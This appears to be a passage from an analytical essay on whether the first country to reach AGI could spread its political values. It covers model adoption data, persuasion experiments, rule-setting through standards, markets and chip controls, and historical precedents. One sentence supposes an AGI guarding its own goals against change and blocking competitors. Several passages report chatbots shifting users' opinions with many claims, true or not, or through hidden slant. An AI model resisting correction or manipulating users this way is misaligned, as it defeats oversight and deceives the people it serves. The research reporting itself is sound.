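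Because an open model's values are easy to change, there is less reason to fear that open Chinese models will set the world's values, or to hope that open American ones will. A hosted American model would keep its values more reliably, but only for people who agree to use it, and governments that distrust Washington have the most reason to avoid depending on it.

### How soon models are replaced

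Even the most secure values last only as long as the model is in use, which is often a short time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by December NIST was listing it among "older models". The three DeepSeek models in CAISI's September test had all come out that year, and by the following July CTGT was working with V4 Flash. When the journal version of the study by Buyl and colleagues appeared in January 2026, most of its 19 models were well out of date. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would cover several generations of models.

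When a developer replaces a model, it can change the values or keep them. A company with the same staff, specification and government will probably produce a successor with similar politics, and text on the internet lasts longer than any particular model. When Waight and colleagues repeated three of their six studies on the newest models available in 2026, they still found the influence of state media. China's measures have also stayed in force as the models they cover were replaced.

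So far, political leanings have lasted because people kept putting them back into new models. A country that reached AGI first would have to keep doing the same, but could do so only in models its own companies trained. Its rivals would train theirs on different text and under different laws. The exception would be if the first AGI could protect its own goals from change and stop anyone from building a competitor.

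## Whether widely used AI changes what people believe

A model's values can spread abroad only if people there use the model and it changes their minds, and neither is certain. American companies run most of the chatbots that people visit, but developers increasingly build on Chinese open-weight models, so no country's models reach everyone. Experiments show that a chatbot can change people's opinions in a few minutes, but most of the change fades within months.

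### Which countries' models people use

Ordinary users mostly visit American chatbots. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) estimates visits from 135 countries to the main American and Chinese chatbot websites. The Chinese share jumped from 3% to 13% in two months, mostly because of DeepSeek's R1. It then fell back, and by August 2025 American sites had about 93% of the world's 8.2 billion monthly visits. Web traffic data leave out organizations that download an open model and run it themselves, as Conversable Economist's *US China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) points out.

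Among those open models, China's are well ahead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, or about 56% of the total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. In February 2026, 70% of the new models that developers adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models.

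Other counts also put China first, but with a smaller share. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41% of the past year's downloads. For the year to August 2025, Stanford researchers found 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. Lambert and Brand left out image generators and other tools that don't write text, which probably explains part of the difference.

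The gap has probably grown since then. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. But a later article in the same newspaper, the Chinese state-run Global Times, gives 3 billion as Qwen's total since its first release.

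Download counts are good evidence of which models developers like to build on, but very weak evidence of how many people read the models' answers. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as the complete ranges of six rival companies. But Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, and automated software tests can request the same small model thousands of times. A company can also download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

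OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, measures use more directly. It counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In the week of 19 to 25 October 2026, Chinese models processed about half of its 188 trillion tokens and American models 12%, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. The article does not give a country for the rest. In February the Chinese share was 6% to 13%, according to CNBC figures in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

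The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* describes the appeal of Chinese open-weight models to developing countries. American companies have switched to these models too. The article's Chinese version, in The Business Times, adds that the models' share of the tokens American companies use on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in December 2024 to 58% in July 2026.

OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts also measure how much work models do, not how much they influence people. A program that repairs code all night uses far more tokens than a person who asks whether immigration lowers wages, but only the person might change their mind about politics.

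### Developing countries

The figures are least reliable for poorer countries. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese chatbots received more than 20% of visits in 11 countries, with the biggest gains in developing countries and in countries close to China. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions.

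Microsoft derived these figures from its own products' data and adjusted them for each country's mix of devices. It also competes with DeepSeek in selling AI. Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, said in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* that there is no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek is pulling ahead in Africa. But he thought cost limited Africans to Meta's Llama, Chinese models and some small African ones.

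DeepSeek has spread because it is free, needs no credit card and works in places where American companies restrict their services. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that its use tends to be higher where it is the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Microsoft estimated that 14.1% of working-age people in the Global South used AI at the end of 2025, compared with 24.7% in the Global North, so most of the Global South market is still open to both the United States and China.

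### Whether the best or the cheapest model spreads furthest

Advocates of racing tend to assume that people everywhere will use the most capable system. That is roughly what has happened with chatbots. Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but Wang and Siler-Evans write that most users never notice the difference because companies in both countries offer free versions. Users can therefore choose the model they like best or the one they heard of first, and so far that has usually been American.

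Developers pay for every token, so they care more about price. A South Korean think tank found that of the 1,845 models South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026, 49.3% were adapted from Chinese models and 35.9% from American ones, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. The think tank put the price of Chinese models' output at about one thirty-fourth that of top-tier models, though over a complete set of test tasks the Chinese models cost about a quarter as much.

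Price doesn't fully explain even developers' choice of models. DeepSeek raised the prices of its latest flagship models in August 2026 and still led OpenRouter in early October, with 41 trillion tokens in a week, compared with 5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models have outscored the best American ones since late 2024. They think a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use because developers pick the best open model by default. Developers seem to want a good enough, cheap model that they can modify, and Chinese companies currently offer the best ones.

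A country could therefore build AGI first and still lose much of the market to a rival that is a year behind but charges less. Businesses might pay a great deal for the first system that could do all of an employee's work, but they would switch once a rival's AGI could do that work for less.

### What one conversation can do

The best evidence on AI's influence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The team didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted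 with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI systems, which all came from American companies, moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation. Champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and done eight hours of paid research, moved it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

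The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and whether the claims were true made little difference.

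This is bad for public debate, but it doesn't obviously favour the country that reaches AGI first. If the advantage comes from writing many claims quickly, a rival's slightly weaker model should have most of it too. The experiments didn't include any Chinese models, so nobody has tested this directly.

The effect also faded. In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave their opinions, mostly about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, the latter too small to tell apart from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues had registered their plans in advance for the experiments but not for this follow-up, though it ran much longer than earlier follow-ups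 of one or two months.

A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single conversation is small, but it could decide a close referendum. The effect could also add up, because many people use a chatbot every day, while participants in the study had usually discussed an issue only once. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, since a country that supplied the world's AI would influence people through years of daily use.

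### Slanted models that nobody asked to persuade

Hackenburg's team told its models to persuade people. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to how a slanted model would influence its users. The researchers gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot to help with two tasks, without telling them that instructions had made some versions liberal and others conservative.

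In one task, participants learned about obscure political subjects, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Their opinions usually moved towards the model's slant, even when it favoured the other party, but only some combinations of party and model had an effect. On subjects that liberals tend to support, even the neutral model moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model had no further effect. This may mean that the neutral model was slanted, or that people support policies such as wildlife protection laws more when they learn what is in them.

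In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide leftover money between four public services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats moved an average of 5.5 percentage points of the budget towards veterans and 3 towards public safety, and took most of it from education. After talking to the liberal model, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave 5 more to education. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

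Fisher and colleagues measured these changes right after each conversation and didn't check whether they lasted. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and its slant was probably stronger than a company would risk in a product. Still, the study suggests that a model can influence people who only wanted information or advice.

A writing assistant could influence people less noticeably, by suggesting how to finish a sentence. Someone who accepts enough suggestions may end up with an essay that argues for a view they didn't start with, and may come to believe it. Fisher and colleagues report that some experiments on such assistants found an influence and others found none. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites one of these experiments, by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), as evidence that writing with a model influences people.

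None of these experiments tested the effect of leaving out or distorting facts that embarrass Beijing, the slant that audits have found most often in Chinese models. A user who has never heard of a protest can't notice that it is missing from an answer. Such omissions may affect beliefs for longer than an argument would, because nothing prompts the user to look for the other side.

### Opinions and basic values

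A person can change their mind about a policy without changing their basic values. Basic values are priorities, such as how much freedom someone would give up for order, that people bring to many questions. Suppose a man opposes a new runway after a chatbot tells him how loud it would be. He may care about quiet and economic growth as much as he did before, and have learned only that the runway would be louder than he thought.

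The experiments mostly measured opinions on single issues. Because Hackenburg's AI systems persuaded people by supplying factual claims, they probably changed what people believed about a policy more than what they wanted from it. Fisher's budget task is closer to a test of priorities, since participants had to trade one public good against another, but the city was imaginary and the conversations lasted only a few minutes.

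The political argument for racing depends on AI changing people's basic values, which would take much more than persuading people in Nairobi to support a different housing policy. Values might still change slowly through many small changes of opinion. Someone who accepts one argument after another for surveillance could come to care less about privacy, and an experiment with a single conversation would not detect that change.

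### When users and models learn from each other

Qiu and colleagues describe how small influences can build up. People learn from a model, then write text and rate answers in ways that reflect what they learned. Developers train the next model on that text and those ratings, and its answers repeat the same beliefs to everyone with more confidence. The researchers suspect that this loop makes opinions less diverse and could end in lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change.

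In the mathematical version, a group of people and one AI model all try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps receiving new measurements, each with some random error. The people tell the model what they believe, the model combines their beliefs, and they use its answer to update their own. Each person mistakenly treats the model's answer as independent evidence, though it is partly based on what that person told it earlier. They therefore count their own opinion twice, and the model then passes the inflated confidence on to everyone else.

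Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much the people and the model trust each other. Let N be the number of participants, including the model, λ₁ the model's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the model. A trust of 0.1 means treating a belief as one tenth as precise as its holder claims. Confidence that goes once around the loop comes back multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

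If the multiplier is below 1, the echo dies away and everyone eventually finds the true number. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives only at a steady rate. Random errors in the early measurements then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, the multiplier is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the echo grows.

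Putting a billion users into this formula would not show that lock-in is certain. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the trust values would fall. Their model also leaves out conversations between people and fact-checkers. Both would give people information that hadn't passed through the AI, though people can also spread each other's mistakes.

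The loop amplifies whatever users happened to believe early on, including random errors, so it doesn't favour the developer's values. A government that wanted to spread its values this way would have to keep adding them to each new model. The loop might then help, but it could just as easily amplify beliefs the government dislikes.

The team then simulated the loop with language, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinion on a subject such as population decline and announced a summary, and the people updated their views. On all four subjects, opinions started out divided and ended up close together near one end of the scale. However, the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and never saw any new evidence. Language models may also agree with each other more readily than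 people do.

Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 real conversations between ChatGPT and users of a website that gave access to it. They sorted the ideas in users' messages into a large tree of related concepts and measured how far apart the ideas were, mainly for subjects such as morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the ideas became less diverse among users of GPT-4 but more diverse among users of GPT-3.5. On the team's main measure, diversity took a downward turn after each of three updates to the models, as the theory predicts if the updates included new data from users.

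Some of the other measures of diversity did not show the same pattern. When the team followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. More importantly, the data show what people typed to a chatbot, not what they believed. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may have the same beliefs and just be using it for other things. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, which seems right, and don't know why the drops happened. The loop is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has changed a population's beliefs.

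### Whether choice and competition cancel the influence

One reason to doubt this is that people may choose models whose answers already match their views. A conservative who uses a conservative chatbot isn't likely to change much. Fisher's results partly support this, since Republicans who talked to the conservative model about conservative subjects already agreed with its views and moved no more than those who talked to the neutral one.

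People don't seem to choose models mainly for their values. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues that censorship has done little to slow the spread of Chinese models. In South Korea, for example, Microsoft found very little use of DeepSeek's chatbot, and the country is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, yet South Korean developers build nearly half of their new models on Chinese ones. Quality and price seem to explain these choices better than political taste does, since ChatGPT became much better at Korean and the Chinese model Qwen is cheap and easy to adapt.

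Another reason for doubt is that the effects of rival models may cancel out. Fisher's liberal and conservative models pushed budgets in opposite directions, so someone who consulted both might end up close to where they started. But few people ask two chatbots the same question. If half a country uses one model and half uses another, average opinion may stay the same while the two halves move further apart. The feedback loop could also divide people this way, if two separate groups each learned from their own model and became certain of different things.

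Hackenburg and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that the company that built the best AI can decide which positions it will argue for, even if both sides of a dispute can use it. If one company's model were far better than any other, the company could hurt a cause everywhere by having the model refuse to argue for it. Several companies now have persuasive models, and American ones already differ politically. A lead in AGI would matter much more if it ended that competition.

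Even then, the leader would have trouble reaching the people whose politics it most wanted to change. DeepSeek is strongest in China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, partly because American services face restrictions there. The US government or the companies themselves imposed some of those restrictions and could lift them. But a government that fears American values can block an American AGI as easily as it blocks an American chatbot, so the AGI would mostly influence people in countries already open to it.

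## Who gets to write the rules for AI

A government can keep a foreign model's values away from most of its people by blocking foreign chatbots. Foreign rules are harder to keep out, because the country's companies may have to follow them to sell their products, buy chips or use a cloud service. A country can get others to follow its rules by shaping technical standards, negotiating treaties, or setting conditions on access to its market and on the chips and services it sells. Having the best AI helps much more with some of these methods than with others.

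### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of making, connecting or testing something. Most standards start as voluntary. A committee agrees on a text, often within the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and companies adopt it so that their products work together and customers trust them. Governments then cite it in laws and purchasing contracts. World Trade Organization members are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company that had no part in writing the standard may then be unable to sell without meeting it.

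Standards tend to last because of network effects, where each user benefits when others use the same thing. Suppose a way of connecting AI systems is worth 10 to a company on its technical merits, plus 1 for every ten other companies that use it. With 100 other companies using it, it is worth 20. A better design is worth 15 on its merits, but it has no users yet, so each company sticks with the old one. If they all switched together, each would get 25, but no company wants to go first.

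Being early helps in setting rules for AI. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. But the protocol works just as well with a Chinese model, and it doesn't affect whether the police may use AI to find dissidents. Rivals probably adopted it so readily because it gave Anthropic little power over them.

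In ISO, each country has one national member with one vote, and a draft standard can fail if more than a quarter of the votes go against it. The first country to build AGI could supply many of the experts who write the drafts, but it would still need other countries to vote for them.

Some products become standards without a committee adopting them. If a city buys cameras, databases and analysis software as a single package, replacing one part with a competitor's is expensive. Drexel warns that Chinese "smart city" systems are spreading in poorer countries with surveillance built into their design. These systems carry political values, but China is selling them without having built AGI.

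### Access to a large market

The European Union has few of the world's leading AI companies, but its laws often change how companies behave elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. The usual example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a finding that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR rights to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had also adopted similar rules.

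Bradford gives five conditions for a country's rules to spread through its market. Siegmann and Anderljung broaden them a little and apply them to AI. The table lists the conditions and how well AI meets them now.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Companies would rather comply than leave | Mostly. American companies sell a lot in Europe, but Chinese ones sell much less software there |
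| Capacity to regulate | Officials must write workable rules and punish violations | Partly. The EU can impose large fines, but the standards for its AI law came late |
| Strict rules | A company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others | Yes for safety and documentation. China is stricter about political content |
| Customers and companies that stay despite the rules | Higher costs must not shrink the market much | Uncertain. A company can hold back a new model |
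| Separate versions that cost a lot | It is then cheaper to sell one version everywhere | Yes for changes to training, no for filters |

The last condition matters most for AI. If a rule affects the early stages of development, a company that wants to comply only in Europe has to build and maintain two models. But a company can comply with a rule that chatbots must tell users they are machines by adding a notice only for Europeans. The EU is therefore more likely to change how companies everywhere train and test their models than what those models say to people in other countries.

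Siegmann and Anderljung assessed the AI Act as the European Commission proposed it in 2021. The Act put most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, an estimated 5% to 15% of the European AI market. They expected the Act to have a worldwide effect on medical devices and some software that manages workers, but thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies tend to build for particular countries. The Commission estimated that compliance would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, which seems too little to drive most companies out of Europe.

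Other governments can also copy the law because they think it is well written or because the EU promotes it in bodies such as ISO. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, so that their local competitors have to meet them too. The EU can also make trade depend on similar rules, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought this implausible for the AI Act.

A country can copy a rule without adopting the values behind it. In its 2021 privacy law, the Chinese government included protections against private companies much like those in the GDPR because it found them useful. It left out protections against the state, which would have limited its own power.

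### The EU AI Act so far

The AI Act became law in August 2024. As Siegmann and Anderljung had thought possible, the final version added duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

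OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act, while Meta refused. The Act's duties, such as checking models for dangerous abilities, probably affect the models that everyone uses, because a company has little reason to check only the version it offers in Europe. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety policies before the duties applied, so it is hard to tell how much the Act changed what they do.

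The high-risk rules, about which Siegmann and Anderljung made their clearest predictions, have been slower to come into force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. The technical standards for companies weren't ready, European businesses had complained about the cost, and some governments feared that strict rules would leave Europe further behind in AI. So a country without a technical lead can still write rules, but it may be more reluctant to enforce them.

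Other legislatures have passed or considered similar laws. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" systems, and Brazil's Senate passed a bill in 2024 that also sorts systems by risk. Siegmann and Anderljung caution that such similarities don't prove influence, because governments that face the same problem may arrive at the same solution.

The EU has shaped American companies' obligations without building a leading model, which contradicts the idea that whoever builds the most advanced AI writes the rules. Its power comes from having a large market that companies want to sell to. The United States has a large market too, and could set conditions for access to it whether or not it reached AGI first.

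AGI could weaken the Brussels effect for a while. The effect works because companies need European customers more than Europe needs any one company. If a single American company had AGI and too few chips to meet demand, it could refuse to serve any country whose rules it disliked. European governments would then face pressure to relax their rules to avoid falling behind economically. Meta did something similar on a smaller scale in 2024, when it withheld a new model from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. Europe could ignore Meta because it had other suppliers. With AGI, Europe would regain much of its bargaining power once a second company offered it.

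### Conditions on chips and services

The United States has more direct leverage over countries that want advanced AI chips. American companies design most of the best ones, and US export law also covers their resale abroad. A foreign data centre may therefore need a licence from the Commerce Department. An owner who breaks the licence's conditions may get no more chips, though those already delivered will keep working.

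In November 2026 the department tightened these controls with a rule meant to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models in somebody else's data centre. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences because the commerce secretary thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the same rule revoked the Biden administration's January 2025 worldwide chip controls. Washington's conditions can evidently change with the president.

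A week later the department agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets aside up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for data centres that American companies run there. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The announced conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, but not how Qatar, a monarchy, may use AI on its own people or what its models should say about politics.

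Washington could ask for more, but every extra demand would give buyers a reason to look elsewhere. Huawei showed a system in July 2026 that links many of its own chips to train large models, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has told investors that being shut out of China helped its competitors build larger groups of customers and developers. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, since it wants to sell there, but sanctions commonly have this problem, because customers will spend more to escape a seller's leverage the more often the seller uses it. An article in Lawfare argues that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap between the United States and China, and that the gap narrowed. Even so, China might have caught up sooner without the controls.

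A company that hosts a model has even tighter control than a chip seller, because it can cut a customer off at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that the department had cited national security but had not published the order. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

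For 18 days, the US government decided who, anywhere in the world, could use two of the most advanced models. This is the clearest case so far of a technical lead giving a government power over foreign users. Foreign banks and ministries that relied on American AI also learned that they could lose access overnight, perhaps without ever being told why. Open-weight models don't carry that risk, and most of the popular ones are Chinese.

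The United States can use its leverage from chips now, without reaching AGI first. That leverage comes from decades of work by chip designers and manufacturers. An all-out race might even reduce it, because Washington can't offer anyone else the chips that American companies need for their own training.

### What Washington and Beijing have achieved

Both governments are also trying to win over other countries without threatening to withhold anything. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems, partly so that other countries would depend less on AI from America's adversaries. When the American AI Exports Program invited proposals in April 2026, William Kimmitt, a senior official, said the program would help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the U.S. Department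 of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

Groups of companies apply to the American AI Exports Program with a package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. In return, American diplomats and trade officials promote the package abroad, and the group may get faster export licences and easier access to government loans. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), no Chinese company may join, the package may not contain Chinese technology in any key layer, and Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind the model. The hardware must also pass a test of how much of its value comes from the United States.

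These requirements specify ownership much more precisely than values. Any American-owned model could qualify, whether its political slant was closer to Gemini's or Grok's.

Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that in November 2026 the department chose 33 groups from 78 applications. Nineteen companies lead the groups, and some lead more than one. The chosen groups get government support but no contract, so the main result so far is a catalogue. A second route, for groups that form around a particular foreign deal, was due to open on 30 November.

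Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, doubt that the catalogue will change much. If the programme supports deals that companies would have made anyway, it achieves nothing new, but deals that need government support are the most likely to fail commercially. The United States also has to compete where China is a credible supplier, and governments there most want to avoid depending on either country. Winter-Levy and Tawil add that visible involvement by the American government may put buyers off in many countries. They think the programme can still work if Washington chooses its target countries carefully and takes their wish for control seriously.

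China has put more effort into institutions. Its non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for shared infrastructure, common standards and help for developing countries, with a central role for the United Nations. At the same time, Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The Arabic news site Arab 48 adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Belarus, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members.

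President Xi Jinping presented the organization as China's response to the developing world, and offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars. He also objected to governments stretching the idea of national security, an understandable complaint given American chip controls. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the organization a "natural development" of an earlier proposal by Xi, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI.

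Xinhua, a state news agency, presents all this as a triumph. The aims it reports, to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", are too vague to constrain developers. China is the only member named in these reports that builds leading models. But members that only use AI still write laws about it, and 29 governments could influence a body such as ISO if they acted as a bloc, though there is no sign yet that they have agreed to vote together.

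China did this while its best models were behind America's. The United States, which also has better chips, has signed valuable supply deals but has not founded a comparable organization. Drexel points to one partial exception, an American-led declaration on the military use of AI. It isn't binding either, but he thinks it has helped the United States lead on rules for autonomous weapons.

Many governments will take what they can from both China and the United States. Indonesia and Brazil joined the Chinese organization in July and came under the new American chip licences in November. The United States cited smuggling as the reason, and nothing suggests it was punishing countries for joining. Both countries can still buy American chips under licence while attending meetings in Shanghai and running Chinese open-weight models, so neither great power can count on writing all their rules.

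### The nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and during that time it tried to write the rules for nuclear technology. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect countries for secret work. No country could veto the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

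The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, a ban on the weapons first and controls later. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to stop its own bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs and would always know how to make more. The Soviet Union also expected countries friendly to the United States to control the new authority. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

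Historians disagree about whether Washington expected Moscow to accept. If the offer was partly for show, its failure is weaker evidence of what a monopoly can achieve. But even a sincere offer would have meant permanent inferiority for the Soviet Union, which could end the monopoly by waiting a few years. A country one or two years behind in AGI would have the same reason to refuse.

Lasting rules came two decades later. By then both superpowers had large arsenals and, as Drexel points out, a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. They presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, and it opened for signature the next year. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The treaty recognised as nuclear powers the five countries that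 had tested a weapon before 1967. Testing early therefore brought a lasting privilege, but China, which tested fifth, got the same legal status as the United States.

Aschenbrenner's claim that American power upheld these rules is partly right. In the 1970s American pressure helped stop nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for protection. It had not stopped the Soviet Union or China from building nuclear weapons earlier. If AGI followed the same pattern, the leading country could impose safety rules on its allies but would have to bargain with its nuclear-armed rivals.

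AGI differs from the atomic bomb, and some of the differences favour the first country to build it. Unlike the bomb, AGI could speed up the research that leads to its successor, so the leader might pull further ahead during the talks. AGI would also be worth a great deal of money, so its owner would have more to offer than Baruch had. It might even help check that everyone was keeping to a treaty.

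Other differences between nuclear weapons and AGI make rules for AGI harder to write. Bombs need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, while anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them in hours. Most countries would also lose little by promising not to build nuclear weapons, but few would promise to do without AGI if they thought it would make them rich. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore a poor model for an AGI agreement, which would have to govern how countries use a technology that nearly all of them want.

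### The open internet

American engineers designed the protocols that connect the world's computers, and the American research network that grew into the internet adopted them in 1983. Nearly every country, including China, uses them today. If being first to a technology lets a country set the rules for how others use it, the internet should be a good example.

The internet's protocols split a message into small packets, label each with an address and pass it from one network to the next, whatever the message says. The designers wanted any kind of computer to be able to send anything, but their design also lets whoever runs a network discard packets. China was therefore able to censor the internet without inventing a new one. It routes foreign traffic through a small number of state-controlled gateways, where equipment gives false answers to requests for a banned site's address, blocks traffic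 to forbidden addresses and breaks connections that look suspicious. Chinese law makes domestic websites responsible for censoring their own content.

The United States gained from being first to develop the internet. Its companies dominated the early web, and until 2016 the body that coordinates internet addresses worked under an American government contract. The internet's technical rules have also lasted more than 40 years, much longer than any AI model is likely to. But they spread so widely because governments with very different politics could all use them, and for the same reason they did little to spread American politics.

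Drexel thinks China's internet might have turned out differently if Washington had used its early influence over it and stopped American companies from helping to build its controls. That might have slowed China down, but it seems less likely to have produced an open Chinese internet, since Beijing badly wanted control and had enough engineers to build the filters itself.

Unlike a protocol, an AI model responds to what people ask. An American company that hosts its own AGI could train it to refuse to help a secret police force, and could close the account of anyone who tried to use it that way. The engineers who designed the internet had no such power over its users. The company could therefore enforce some of its rules abroad for as long as its AGI had no good substitute.

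## How AGI could make a political order permanent

A government that ruled through AGI could use it to stop anyone from replacing that government, so its influence might last much longer than an AI company's. Companies replace their AI models within a year or two, a chatbot's effect on opinions mostly fades, and customers can leave an AGI supplier once it has a competitor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case for lasting government control in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They write much less about whether anyone would do it.

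### What counts as lock-in

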